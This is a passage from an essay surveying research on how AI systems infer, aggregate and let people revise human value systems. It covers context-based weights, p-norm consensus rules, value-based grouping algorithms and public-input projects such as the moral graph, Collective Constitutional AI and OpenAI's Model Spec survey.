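Some apparent inconsistency disappears once a system takes the situation into account. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose giving each person a separate set of weights for each kind of context. A person's score for an option e in context c is:

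A(c, e) = W(c) · G(e)

G(e) records how well the option serves each value, which they assume that society agrees on. W(c) contains the person's own weights in that context, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Their example is someone choosing a route for a leisure trip or a business trip. Suppose she gives ecology 0.7 and speed 0.3 on holiday, but 0.2 and 0.8 when travelling for work:

| Route | Ecology | Speed | Leisure score | Business score | Score with averaged weights |
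|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Plane | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

She clearly prefers the train for holidays and the plane for work. Averaging her weights would make her look nearly indifferent, and a system that did this might dismiss her choices as noise. A system should check whether someone's answers vary with the situation before treating them as unstable. The kidney studies largely avoided this problem because participants answered the same question about the same patients.

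If every choice has its own context, some set of weights can explain any behaviour, so the weights predict nothing. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that a model might assign different weights at 9:00 and 9:01. They suggest limiting the number of contexts and, if possible, using rules that people can understand. They have not yet tested the architecture on real data.

People may want to set such conditions themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to see only societal security and caring in political posts. Their sliders don't allow this, because each weight applies to the whole feed. The researchers suggest letting people describe what they want in ordinary language, or combine values with "and" and "or".

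A revision needs a scope as well as a new weight. If the traveller gives ecology more weight after a business trip, the system should apply the change to business trips and ask whether she also wants it for holidays. Sometimes the weights are right but the system has misidentified the context. If it classified the journey to her sister's wedding as a business trip because it fell on a Tuesday, changing her weights for business trips would make its advice worse on real ones.

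## Revising the value system of a group

Even if every resident accepts her own weights, the municipality must still combine them to report what the town cares about. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) combine weights by finding the group weights closest to everyone's. The result depends on how they measure closeness.

### Choosing a distance

Suppose three neighbours weight the landscape in a decision about wind turbines. Aukje gives it 0.2, Bouke 0.3, and Wytske, whose windows face the site, 0.9. Any group weight will be some distance from each of them. Lera-Leri and colleagues raise each distance to a power p, add up the results, and look for the group weight with the smallest total. With several values and people of unequal influence, they minimise

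U_p = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · |Rᵢ[j] − R_S[j]|^p ]^(1/p)

Here Rᵢ[j] is the weight or rank that person i gives to value j, R_S[j] is the group's, and wᵢ is the person's influence. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extends the formula to larger tables, such as one showing the values each person considers relevant to each policy option.

A higher p makes large distances count for more. At p = 1, being 0.6 away counts the same as two people being 0.3 away. At p = 2 it counts twice as much, and at p = ∞ only the largest distance matters. For the three neighbours, this gives:

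| p | The group weight is | Result | Result if Wytske reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the middle person's weight (the median) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | the average | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| ∞ | halfway between the two extremes | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In this family, the utilitarian rule is p = 1 and the egalitarian rule is p = ∞. Both labels depend on moral assumptions. The utilitarian rule minimises total distance, which minimises total harm only if being twice as far from the result is twice as bad. If small gaps hardly matter and large ones do serious harm, a utilitarian might prefer the average. The egalitarian rule considers only the largest gap on any single value, so it can favour someone who is very far from the group on one value over someone who is fairly far on all five.

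### What p changes in real data

The 2022 paper applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey, using two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's weight for religiosity was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. Nobody asked them to weigh religion against permissiveness, and the paper offers the results only as an illustration. The 2024 paper gives these group weights for religiosity:

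| p | All countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Religiosity outranks permissiveness when its weight is above 0.5. If countries are weighted by population, the order therefore reverses between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞, the result is halfway between Czechia and Georgia, and neither the other 32 countries nor population affects it.

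The figure of 0.504 is one of many equally good results at p = 1. Because the number of countries is even, any weight between those of the 17th and 18th countries in order, Lithuania (0.48) and Russia (0.51), gives the same total distance. A weight of 0.49 would have been equally good and would have put permissiveness first, so the choice of p did not determine whether permissiveness came first.

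The egalitarian formula can also have several solutions, because it determines the consensus only for the item with the widest disagreement. The 2022 paper reports a consensus of 0.234 on how non-religious people judge divorce, while the 2024 paper reports 0.159, and both values satisfy the formula. A municipality that uses this method should publish both its choice of p and how it breaks ties.

The 2024 paper also combined the value rankings of 795 participants in the Frisian energy survey. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature shared first place, and the other three values tied behind them. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness came first, nature second, and the other three still tied. At p = ∞, all five values tied. In a group this large, each value probably has someone who ranks it first and someone who ranks it last, so all five end up halfway between, in third place.

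The egalitarian result reduced the largest gap between a participant and the group from three places to two, while raising the average gap by only 8%. But it contains a five-way tie, which is of little use to a council.

The participants' views on which values matter for which options were even harder to combine. At p = 1, the group result linked no value to any option, because no link had majority support. The most common link, between leadership and the option in which the municipality takes the lead, appeared in 45.2% of the individual tables. At p = ∞, every link scored 0.5, so only the average was informative.

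### Why exaggeration pays

Like Amber's misreport, Wytske's exaggeration of 0.1 does not change the group weight at p = 1, because Bouke stays in the middle. At p = ∞, it moves the group weight by 0.05, however many people take part. It also moves the average, but only by 0.0001 in a town of 1,000 people. A rule that protects the person furthest away is easy to manipulate because it has to respond to what that person reports.

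Aukje can respond by reporting 0. The egalitarian result is then 0.5, halfway between two false reports. If people at both ends always exaggerate as much as they can, the result will be 0.5 no matter what anyone really wants.

Liscio and colleagues propose working with economists and social scientists on ways to encourage truthful reporting, and testing how much misreporting the process can withstand. They don't recommend a particular mechanism. Each of the obvious ones has a cost:

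- The median is safe from this kind of exaggeration, but it treats Wytske's 0.9 exactly like 0.31.
- Dropping the highest and lowest 1% of reports stops a lone exaggerator. It also removes honest people with very unusual values, whom the egalitarian rule is supposed to protect.
- Estimating weights from choices and written reasons makes lying more expensive, because Wytske would have to take points away from options she likes. But it also makes it harder for her to correct a wrong estimate.
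- Applying the egalitarian rule to groups of, say, at least 50 residents means that one person can hardly move the result. Someone who shares her values with nobody loses her protection.

The most serious problem for a system that invites people to revise their weights is that preventing exaggeration conflicts with allowing corrections. A reasonable compromise is to change a person's own profile as soon as she asks, but to require a reason before an extreme new weight can affect an egalitarian group result. Requiring a reason puts an extra burden on people with unusual values, so the municipality should do it only when one person's report would visibly change the group result.

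The archived surveys can't show how common exaggeration would be. Residents answered the energy survey two years before anyone proposed combining their values in this way.

### Who may change p

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to a "decision-maker". They advise this person to plot how the result changes as p rises, and to weigh the increase in the average gap against the reduction in the largest one. They also show that the effect of a given p depends on the data. In the Dutch data, the result became closer to the egalitarian one than to the utilitarian one at about p = 3, but in the European data this happened between 2 and 3.

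This is a good reason to look at the data before choosing p, but a decision-maker who has seen the European results could choose p = 2 to put permissiveness first, or p = 3 to put religiosity first, and present either choice as a matter of principle. The municipality should therefore either commit to a rule before it sees the results or publish the results for several values of p.

Amber could not change the rule alone, and it is unclear whether people who disagree about values could agree on p. They might, because people with opposed politics often accept the same voting rules, and someone who doesn't know whether she will be in the minority next time has a reason to want some protection for minorities.

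But the three neighbours already know that Aukje and Bouke do best at p = 1 and Wytske does best at p = ∞. If they vote on p, p = 1 wins by two to one, so the majority decides how much to protect the minority. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to let each person choose her own p, but combining those choices would require another rule, and people could disagree about that too.

Residents often don't need to agree on a setting for p. In the energy survey, the order of the values was the same at every p from 2 to 10, so residents who favoured different settings in that range could all accept that order. Liscio and colleagues suggest computing results under several ethical principles at once, which would show where the choice of principle matters. Where it does, the council has to choose a principle and should say which one it followed.

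*Finding our common moral values* (2025) argues that how value systems are combined should depend on the alignment problem. A high p is easier to justify when a turbine would make one family's house unpleasant to live in than when everyone's energy bill would change slightly.

### Letting several groups form

Nobody gives the landscape the average weight of 0.47, and Wytske's weight is especially far from it. The municipality could instead report one value system for Aukje and Bouke and another for Wytske. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* proposes a way to find such groups without choosing the number of groups in advance.

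Each person has weights, a table of how well each option serves each value, and two *confidence bounds*. The bounds limit how far a group's weights and table may be from her own. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Link every pair of people whose weights and tables are close enough to satisfy the stricter of their bounds.
2. Move each person's provisional position a little toward the positions of the people she is linked to, while also pulling it back toward her original one.
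3. Cut the links between people who are now too far apart, and add links between people who have come close enough.
4. Repeat until the positions settle. People who are still connected share one value system.

The method penalizes changes to a person's original weights more heavily for the values she cares about most. It divides each change in a weight by one minus her original weight, then squares the result. The penalty for moving a weight away from 0.8 is therefore 16 times the penalty for moving one the same distance away from 0.2.

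This is a sensible way to protect what matters most to people, but it gives single-minded people a lot of influence. Suppose the three neighbours divide all their weight between landscape and cost, and their bounds are wide enough to keep them in one group. The formula then gives landscape a weight of 0.71, above even the egalitarian result of 0.55. If Wytske reports 0.95 instead of 0.9, the formula's result rises to 0.89.

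The bounds provide some defence against exaggeration. If Wytske exaggerates, Aukje and Bouke can set tighter bounds and form their own group, leaving her with a result that affects nobody else. She may therefore lose the influence she was trying to gain.

The researchers tested the method on the energy survey and on 36 European countries. They set the bounds themselves, using the distances between participants, and gave everyone the same ones:

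| Bounds | Groups in the energy survey | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 45 | 11 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 |
| Wide | 3 | 1 |
| Widest | 1 | not tested |

With medium bounds, the countries split into two groups. One, made up mostly of Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, leaned toward religiosity, and the other, mostly Western European, leaned toward permissiveness. In the energy survey, one of the eight groups ranked becoming the energy supplier of the Netherlands first and another ranked it last. A municipality should check how many people are in each group before acting on such a contrast, because with tight bounds, many of the 45 groups contained only one person.

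Participants were generally closer to their group's value system than to a single consensus computed with Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. Some of this improvement is expected, because having more groups allows a closer fit. The comparison also used the new method's measure of closeness, which the older method doesn't optimise.

A resident could change more here than under a single consensus. She could revise her weights, her view of what each option does for each value, and how far she is willing to compromise. But the experiment doesn't show whether people can choose sensible bounds, because nobody asked them to.

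### Learning the groups from choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) finds groups without first estimating each person's weights. Its algorithm starts with several sets of weights and assigns each person to the set that best predicts her choices. It then adjusts each set to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Occasionally it also adds or removes a group, or randomly changes the weights, to look for a better solution.

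The algorithm looks for groups that fit their members well but differ from one another. *Representativeness* is the average share of a person's choices that her group's weights predict. *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar groups disagree about the choices in the data. The algorithm tries to maximise conciseness / (1 − representativeness).

The researchers tested it on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. They assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single set of weights predicted 80.7% of the choices, and three sets predicted 84.5%:

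| Group | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Main weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 |
| Time | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 |
| Cost | 38 | cost 0.89 |

The improvement is about one more correct prediction for every three travellers. Still, the groups seem to reflect real differences between travellers. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, even though the algorithm had no data on why anyone was travelling.

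The comfort group is harder to interpret. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, the algorithm could rank either as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the single set of weights relied entirely on comfort. Some of the 262 travellers may therefore be in the comfort group because the algorithm adjusted its definition of comfort to fit their choices.

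The designers also influenced the number of groups. The algorithm always used as many groups as they allowed, from two to twelve. Its score was best with two, but they preferred three because two hardly improved the predictions. Their preference is defensible, but it determines whether the 38 travellers who care mainly about cost appear in the results.

A traveller can't change much in this system. Different choices could move her to another group, but she can't reject all the groups, which confidence bounds would let her do. The method also assumes that everyone understands each value in roughly the same way. The decentralised method would better suit residents who disagree about what fairness means, because its groups can also form around different interpretations.

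*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to continuous revision. Its version handles sequences of decisions and repeatedly asks people to compare possible courses of action, both overall and for each value separately. It uses the answers to update the meaning of the values, the weights and the groups. It also learns how an AI system should act on behalf of each group.

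So far, the people answering have been simulated. On comparisons that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the method reached these levels of representativeness:

| Method | 15 simulated firefighters | 28 simulated car users |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, without repeated questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Competing method, with repeated questions | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

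Repeated questions seem to help, especially in the more complicated car simulation. But the 28 car users had 14 different value systems, and the method sorted them into only four to six groups. So the method can make good predictions while grouping together people who value different things.

Each simulated person also supplied 100 comparisons for each value and another 100 overall before the repeated questions began. Few residents would answer that many, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will need fewer questions. A real participant's answers could influence her group and the shared meaning of each value, but the designers would still set the maximum number of groups.

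### Does grouping people divide them?

Sorting residents by their values could deepen their disagreements. People may start to identify with the label an algorithm gave them, and politicians may tell each group what it wants to hear. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* itself suggests using the groups to design targeted electoral campaigns.

The paper responds to the worry about segregation by arguing that the groups are not permanent, because people can keep discovering others and forming new links. The algorithm does allow this, but it links only people who are already similar. The method gives Aukje no reason to listen to Wytske if their bounds stay fixed. Bringing them together would require something else, such as deliberation.

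A better reply is that a single consensus doesn't remove the division. Aukje and Wytske disagree just as much when the municipality publishes only their average, and Wytske may feel more alienated by a result presented as including her views. Separate results at least show the council that a minority exists and what it wants.

The municipality can reduce the risks by finding new groups for each question, because someone who sides with Wytske on turbines may side with Aukje on parking. It can also publish the groups' value systems without naming the members. Decentralised computation could also protect privacy, since people need to share their data only with those they are linked to. The experiments did not test this advantage, because they let everyone access everyone else.

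Separate value systems help less when the council has to make one decision for everyone, such as whether to build a wind farm or leave the site empty. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore plan to find communities with similar values, compute a consensus for each, and then combine the results.

For the Swiss travellers, the result would still depend heavily on the last step. The three groups give comfort weights of 0.92, 0.26 and 0.06. If a railway company could design only one timetable, it would have to choose between averaging the groups by size, which gives comfort a weight of 0.69, counting them equally, which gives 0.41, and using the median traveller's group, which gives 0.92. Travellers would have as much reason to dispute that choice as the neighbours have to dispute p.

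## Who takes part in revision, and how

The Swiss travellers only chose between routes, and researchers did everything else, but people can have much more influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) places participation on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the project. A scale for value inference needs another level below consultation, because a system can infer people's values without asking them anything.

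### From being observed to owning the process

| Position | What a participant could change |
|---|---|
| Observed | Nothing directly. Her later behaviour may shift her estimated weights, but she may never see them |
| Consulted | Her own labels and weights. She can propose a new value or object to the aggregation rule, but the organisers decide |
| Deciding together | The shared value list, its definitions, the reach of a correction and the aggregation rule, by agreement or vote with the organisers |
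| Owning | All of these, plus whether to infer values at all, who runs the system and who sees the results |

Residents took part in the Frisian energy consultation in different ways. Some drafted the options with experts, most could only respond to those options, and a small forum turned the responses into advice for the council. Researchers later inferred value rankings from the residents' archived answers without involving them.

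One person can also have different amounts of control over different parts of a system. X users who set their own value sliders made the final decision on their weights but had no influence over how GPT-4o rated the posts.

Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory AI, and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. The researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time and money. This was the state of practice in 2023, before most work on language models that infer values from conversation.

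Critics of such projects call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only select or evaluate options that someone else has defined. Dividing 100 points among six energy options comes close to this. The label is a little harsh for Súdwest-Fryslân, where other residents had drafted the options and everyone could write down reasons. It would fit a system that only asks people to rank a finished list of values.

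### Reflecting alone and deliberating with others

Liscio and colleagues propose guided self-reflection and deliberation as ways to revise inferred values. They argue that values are often implicit in people's thinking, and that people may be able to express them only in concrete situations.

In self-reflection, an AI agent starts from something the person did, such as Amber's upvote for keeping schools open, because that is easier to explain than how much she values safety in general. The agent also explains how it ranked her values. Liscio and colleagues want explanations that people can act on. If the agent tells Amber it ranked freedom first because of three particular comments, she can dispute its reading of one of them, which she couldn't do if it gave her only a confidence score.

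In deliberation, Amber meets people who rank values differently. She may not have considered how the rules affect a bus driver who can't keep his distance from passengers. An agent could help by finding people with other views or by moderating the discussion. Liscio and colleagues note that discussions on unmoderated platforms are often poor because of polarisation and a lack of inclusivity. Human moderators improve these discussions, but a large consultation would need a great many moderators. Software could add targeted comments that get participants to respond to one another.

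Reflection is enough when the mistake is in Amber's own profile. To change the value list or the aggregation rule, she and her agent would have to deliberate with the other stakeholders and their agents.

The order of reflection and deliberation matters because reflection mostly brings out corrections, while deliberation can also change people's minds. If Amber confirms her profile before the discussion and revises it afterwards, the system can record which revisions were corrections and which were changes of mind. Liscio and colleagues propose both activities as a research agenda.

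### Agreeing to the inference and challenging it

For value inference to be legitimate, Liscio and colleagues argue, people must consent to it and must have explicit channels for questioning its results.

People should consent to each use separately. Someone who agrees to advise a municipality on energy has not thereby agreed to let a model rank their values, or to let the municipality reuse that ranking in a decision about parking. People should also be able to withdraw. The municipality can easily delete Femke's profile, but by then her labels may have trained a classifier and her weights may be part of a published group result. It should tell her in advance which of these uses it can undo.

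Drawing on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, Liscio and colleagues suggest that consent involves more than permission, and that value inference could help evaluate whether an action suits the person who agreed to it. This might catch cases where someone clicked "agree" on something that conflicts with what she cares about. But the reasoning becomes circular when the inference is in dispute. A system that wrongly infers that a user ranks convenience above privacy would also conclude that she doesn't mind being profiled. Inferred values can therefore be a reason to ask her again, but not a substitute for asking.

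Refusals also affect the group result. If the residents who care most about privacy are the most likely to refuse, the municipality will underestimate how much the town values privacy. It should at least publish how many people refused, and it could ask them one optional question about why they refused.

A channel for dissent must reach someone who can change the disputed part. If Amber's objection to the value list goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, she has little more influence than someone the system only observes. The municipality should give reasons when it answers objections, and it should publish the objections it rejects so that residents who share them can find one another.

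### Four processes and what they changed

Four recent projects gave participants very different amounts of influence. In the workshops behind *Co-Constructing Alignment*, the researchers who took part designed ways to respond when a language model works against their values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) had people build a *moral graph*, a map of which values they consider wiser in which contexts. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for principles and trained a model on them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgements with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

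| Process | Who took part | What they could alter | What then changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 12 researchers from various disciplines | The problem to solve, the values at stake and the design of a remedy | No working system; the result was a set of ideas |
| Moral graph | 500 Americans | Their own value descriptions and the links between values | A graph with 85 values and 100 links |
| Public constitution | 1,002 Americans | Statements about how a chatbot should behave | An experimental model trained on the selected statements |
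| Model Spec survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of model answers and criteria for judging them | Some wording in the Model Spec |

The Anthropic and OpenAI projects revise written principles for a model. They do not infer a value system for each participant, so they provide no evidence about how well people can correct one. Their experience is still relevant to revising the shared parts of a framework. A municipality revising its value list, for example, also has to decide who may take part, which proposals to drop, how to word the rest and whether to act on them.

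### Workshops and a moral graph

The participants in *Co-Constructing Alignment* kept diaries for two weeks and then spent about three hours in a workshop. The organisers gave them no list of values, to avoid influencing which ones they raised. One participant had asked ChatGPT how to handle distress in a study. The answer suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would make the research less faithful to lived experience. That participant's group aimed to work carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people. Others proposed a slider for trading off values, a world map showing where an answer's perspective comes from, and daily limits on use.

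Several groups regarded *not* using the model as a legitimate way to act on their values. This is a problem for any system that learns from behaviour. A system that treats silence as indifference, like the model in the study by Yun and colleagues, would draw the wrong conclusion about someone who stopped talking to it on principle.

Even these academics often struggled in the workshops to identify the value at stake in an unsatisfactory answer, and to turn that value into a feature that someone could build. *Co-Constructing Alignment* warns that such controls may be only for show unless developers can translate what users enter into changes in the model.

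The moral graph comes closer to value inference. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering, then drafted a card describing the underlying value. The participant could edit the card until it was right, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. A card is more specific than the name of a value. Two people who both say "honesty" might have different cards, one about stating how strong the evidence is and the other about noticing how others could misunderstand one's words.

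To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a given context. Participants judged whether the person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old value, or balances it with other values, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. A link enters the graph if most participants who judge it agree that the person became wiser.

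The method then ranks the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. If participants judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D inherits support from A. A simple vote would lose this information. "Informed autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one value on one question, but it suggests that the method can bring out relevant experience that a vote would miss.

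The same feature gives a lot of power to whoever judges the last link. The few people who compare D with A help decide where all of A's support goes. The 500 participants judged three stories each, so the 100 links received an average of at most 15 judgements.

Participants also saw where their own value had ended up, alongside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. That is impressive, since the process shows many people a value ranked wiser than theirs. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. Wu's experiment, in which people defended choices they hadn't made, suggests that the effect could be large. A good test would be to write equally persuasive stories in both directions and see whether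 participants still prefer the same direction.

Some conflicts have no wiser value to settle them, so the graph left out about 4% of comparisons. When judgements form a circle, the paper suggests using separate models for different people or holding a vote.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

For the public constitution, participants voted on statements on Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because training a model on principles can't give it the means to report anything. This is sensible, but it discards a request for a different kind of product. A municipality could pass such requests on to someone who can act on them.

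Huang and colleagues selected statements by *group-aware consensus*. The software sorted participants into groups that voted alike, and the score of a statement s is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Suppose one group contains 65% of participants and 95% of them agree with a statement, while 40% of the other group do. Overall support is 76%, but the score is only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). The cut-off was 0.723, so with the two groups the software found, a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it.

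*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is true for smaller minorities. If 5% of each group strongly oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.90 and easily passes. The objection is unfair when applied to large blocs, since either of the two groups could block a statement.

Anthropic's existing constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were used. It contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public to keep the two models comparable and make training more likely to succeed. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

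Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did as well as the other in language and mathematics. However, its answers reflected the political opinions of every group of Americans less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. They think that following the public's wish for impartiality led the model to decline to answer political questions more often, which made its answers less like people's own opinions.

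Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet studied how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. So participants could find their idea in the constitution without knowing whether it affected the model's behavior. People who revise a value list should be able to see how their changes affect the results.

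OpenAI gave participants a narrower task. They ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their choices, rated criteria for a good answer, and wrote their own. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

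Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposals, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises the outcome. One adopted change clarified that the rule allowing political content for a broad audience applies whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two others:

- Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great.
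- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards first.

After the second proposal, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an erotica feature in October 2025. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that the feature ran into technical problems in testing, and that by March 2026 the company was retreating from it to concentrate on business tools. Public support did not decide the matter at any stage. Caution was reasonable, since participants had judged single answers without considering, for example, children's safety, but this was because of how OpenAI had set up the task. The company also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and lists this among the project's limitations.

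In a second round, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) went a little further in *CoVal*, using criteria that participants had rated from −10 to 10 to infer the values behind their preferences. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 8 on average has a weight of 16, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 8 has a weight of 8. This gives criteria added by one person considerable influence.

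The short version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and loses much of the disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context. The short version omits both preferences. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

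The test of the criteria included 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The returning participants ranked new answers, so the test shows that the criteria have some predictive value. It doesn't show whether people would recognise the four-line summary as their own view, which matters most for revision.

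### Who is missing, and who sets the agenda

All four projects left out people the results could affect. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot. They cite a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large part of the population. They also couldn't balance the sample by race. OpenAI required participants to read English, although participants could explain their choices in their own language. The workshops recruited through academic networks.

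More demanding processes exclude more people. The moral graph had 500 participants and took a typical one 15 minutes. The workshops had only 12 and took three hours per person, not counting the diaries. Three hours is a lot to ask of someone with two jobs or small children. *Co-Constructing Alignment* recommends keeping such work optional and asking for it only when the stakes are high or something has clearly gone wrong. It would make sense for a municipality to give everyone a quick way to correct their own profile, and to pay a smaller group, drawn by lot, to work on the value list and the aggregation rule. Everyone else should then have a chance to object to that group's proposals. Some projects save effort by letting other people or AI models stand in for the participants, which raises other problems.

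The projects also differ in who set the agenda. The workshop participants could decide what the problem was, but had no power over any model. OpenAI's participants influenced a document that governs widely used products, but the company chose the prompts, generated the answers and decided which proposals to adopt. It was also less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec. Across the four projects, participants had less choice over what to discuss when the process could change more in practice. Four cases don't prove a general rule, but organisations have a reason to behave this way, since an open agenda is riskier for them when the results have practical effects.

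A municipality can give residents some control over the agenda while keeping the final decision. It could require the council to discuss a value or an aggregation rule whenever, say, 50 residents ask. Any change would still need the council's vote.

### When to stop

Revision could go on forever, but a council eventually needs results. Liscio and colleagues compare deciding when to stop to judging *saturation* in qualitative research, the point at which new interviews stop producing new themes. They suggest considering how the results develop from round to round, whether stakeholders approve of each step, and how much time and effort the process takes. They leave the exact stopping criterion as an open research problem.

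Saturation, the point at which new rounds add no values to the list, is easy to measure, but it shows only that the list is complete for people like those who have taken part. Successive rounds with 100 residents might add six values, then two, then none. If most of those residents own their homes, a round with tenants may well add more. So the final round should be held with the groups that have had the fewest participants so far.

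Approval rates also need careful interpretation. In the moral graph, 11% of participants, about 55 people, did not agree that their value had a fair position. That may be acceptable if they held many different values, but if most of them held the same one, the graph has a specific fault that another round could fix.

Whether another round is worth residents' time depends on what it could change. If the council would approve the same energy plan whether cost-effectiveness or nature comes first, it needn't take up more of their time to settle the order. If the order determines whether a wind farm goes ahead, another month is probably worth it. The municipality should set its criteria for stopping in advance, because an organiser free to stop at any time could do so when the results suit it.

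The reason for involving people also affects when to stop seeking their input. Delgado and colleagues distinguish the view that participation produces better outcomes from the view that affected people simply ought to have a say. On the first view, the municipality can stop once further input no longer improves the inference. On the second, people keep the right to object even if the inference is perfectly accurate.

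Both views allow a round to close for one decision while people can still submit corrections. A Frisian resident who changed her mind after the council's vote was too late to influence it, but if her profile carried a date, the next consultation could start from what she thinks now.

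## Which parts of revision can be automated

Keeping every profile open to correction between consultations is more work than a municipality can do by hand. A revision has five stages: noticing a problem, diagnosing its cause, proposing a change, approving it and applying it. A machine may be fit to do only some of these alone.

Suppose a resident called Sjoerd writes in Frisian about *mienskip*, and the classifier labels his answer "leadership". Software detects that Frisian answers have unusual labels, finds that the classifier can't interpret the word, proposes "cooperation" instead, approves its own proposal and updates his ranking. Few people would object to this, but many more would object if the same software used the same five stages to delete leadership from the value list.

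### The argument against full automation

Liscio and colleagues hold that the adjustment of value inference "should not be fully automatic", because meaningful human control requires the involvement of the relevant stakeholders. They are not against automation as such, since they let Amber's agent investigate the gap between her values and the group's. Their reasons for keeping people involved can be set out as an argument:

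1. Values are partly implicit in people's thinking, so data about what people do and say leave them underdetermined.
2. People discover what they value by reflecting and deliberating, and nobody can do this for them.
3. Value inference is legitimate only if the people concerned take part, consent and have a way to object.
4. Therefore, people must be involved in adjusting it.

Language models that read long conversations have weakened the first premise since 2023. *Value Faces* inferred separate value profiles for different relationships from 79 chat logs that 18 people supplied. Before seeing the results, participants said whether they showed more of a given value toward one person than toward another. When neutral answers are excluded, they agreed with the system about the direction 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they were asked only about the largest differences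 the system had found. In the month-long chatbot study by Yun and colleagues, one man never discussed national security, but the model gave it the same score as he did, 5 out of 6, based on his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

An implicit value can leave evidence, but some of that evidence never reaches the system. One participant in *Value Faces* texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important. Another had written messages that looked threatening and religious because of an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. A better model would recognize more of these jokes, but it still wouldn't have access to the phone calls. A model's confidence also doesn't reliably reflect missing evidence. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the model reported 95% confidence in the score for avoiding shame that the participant rejected.

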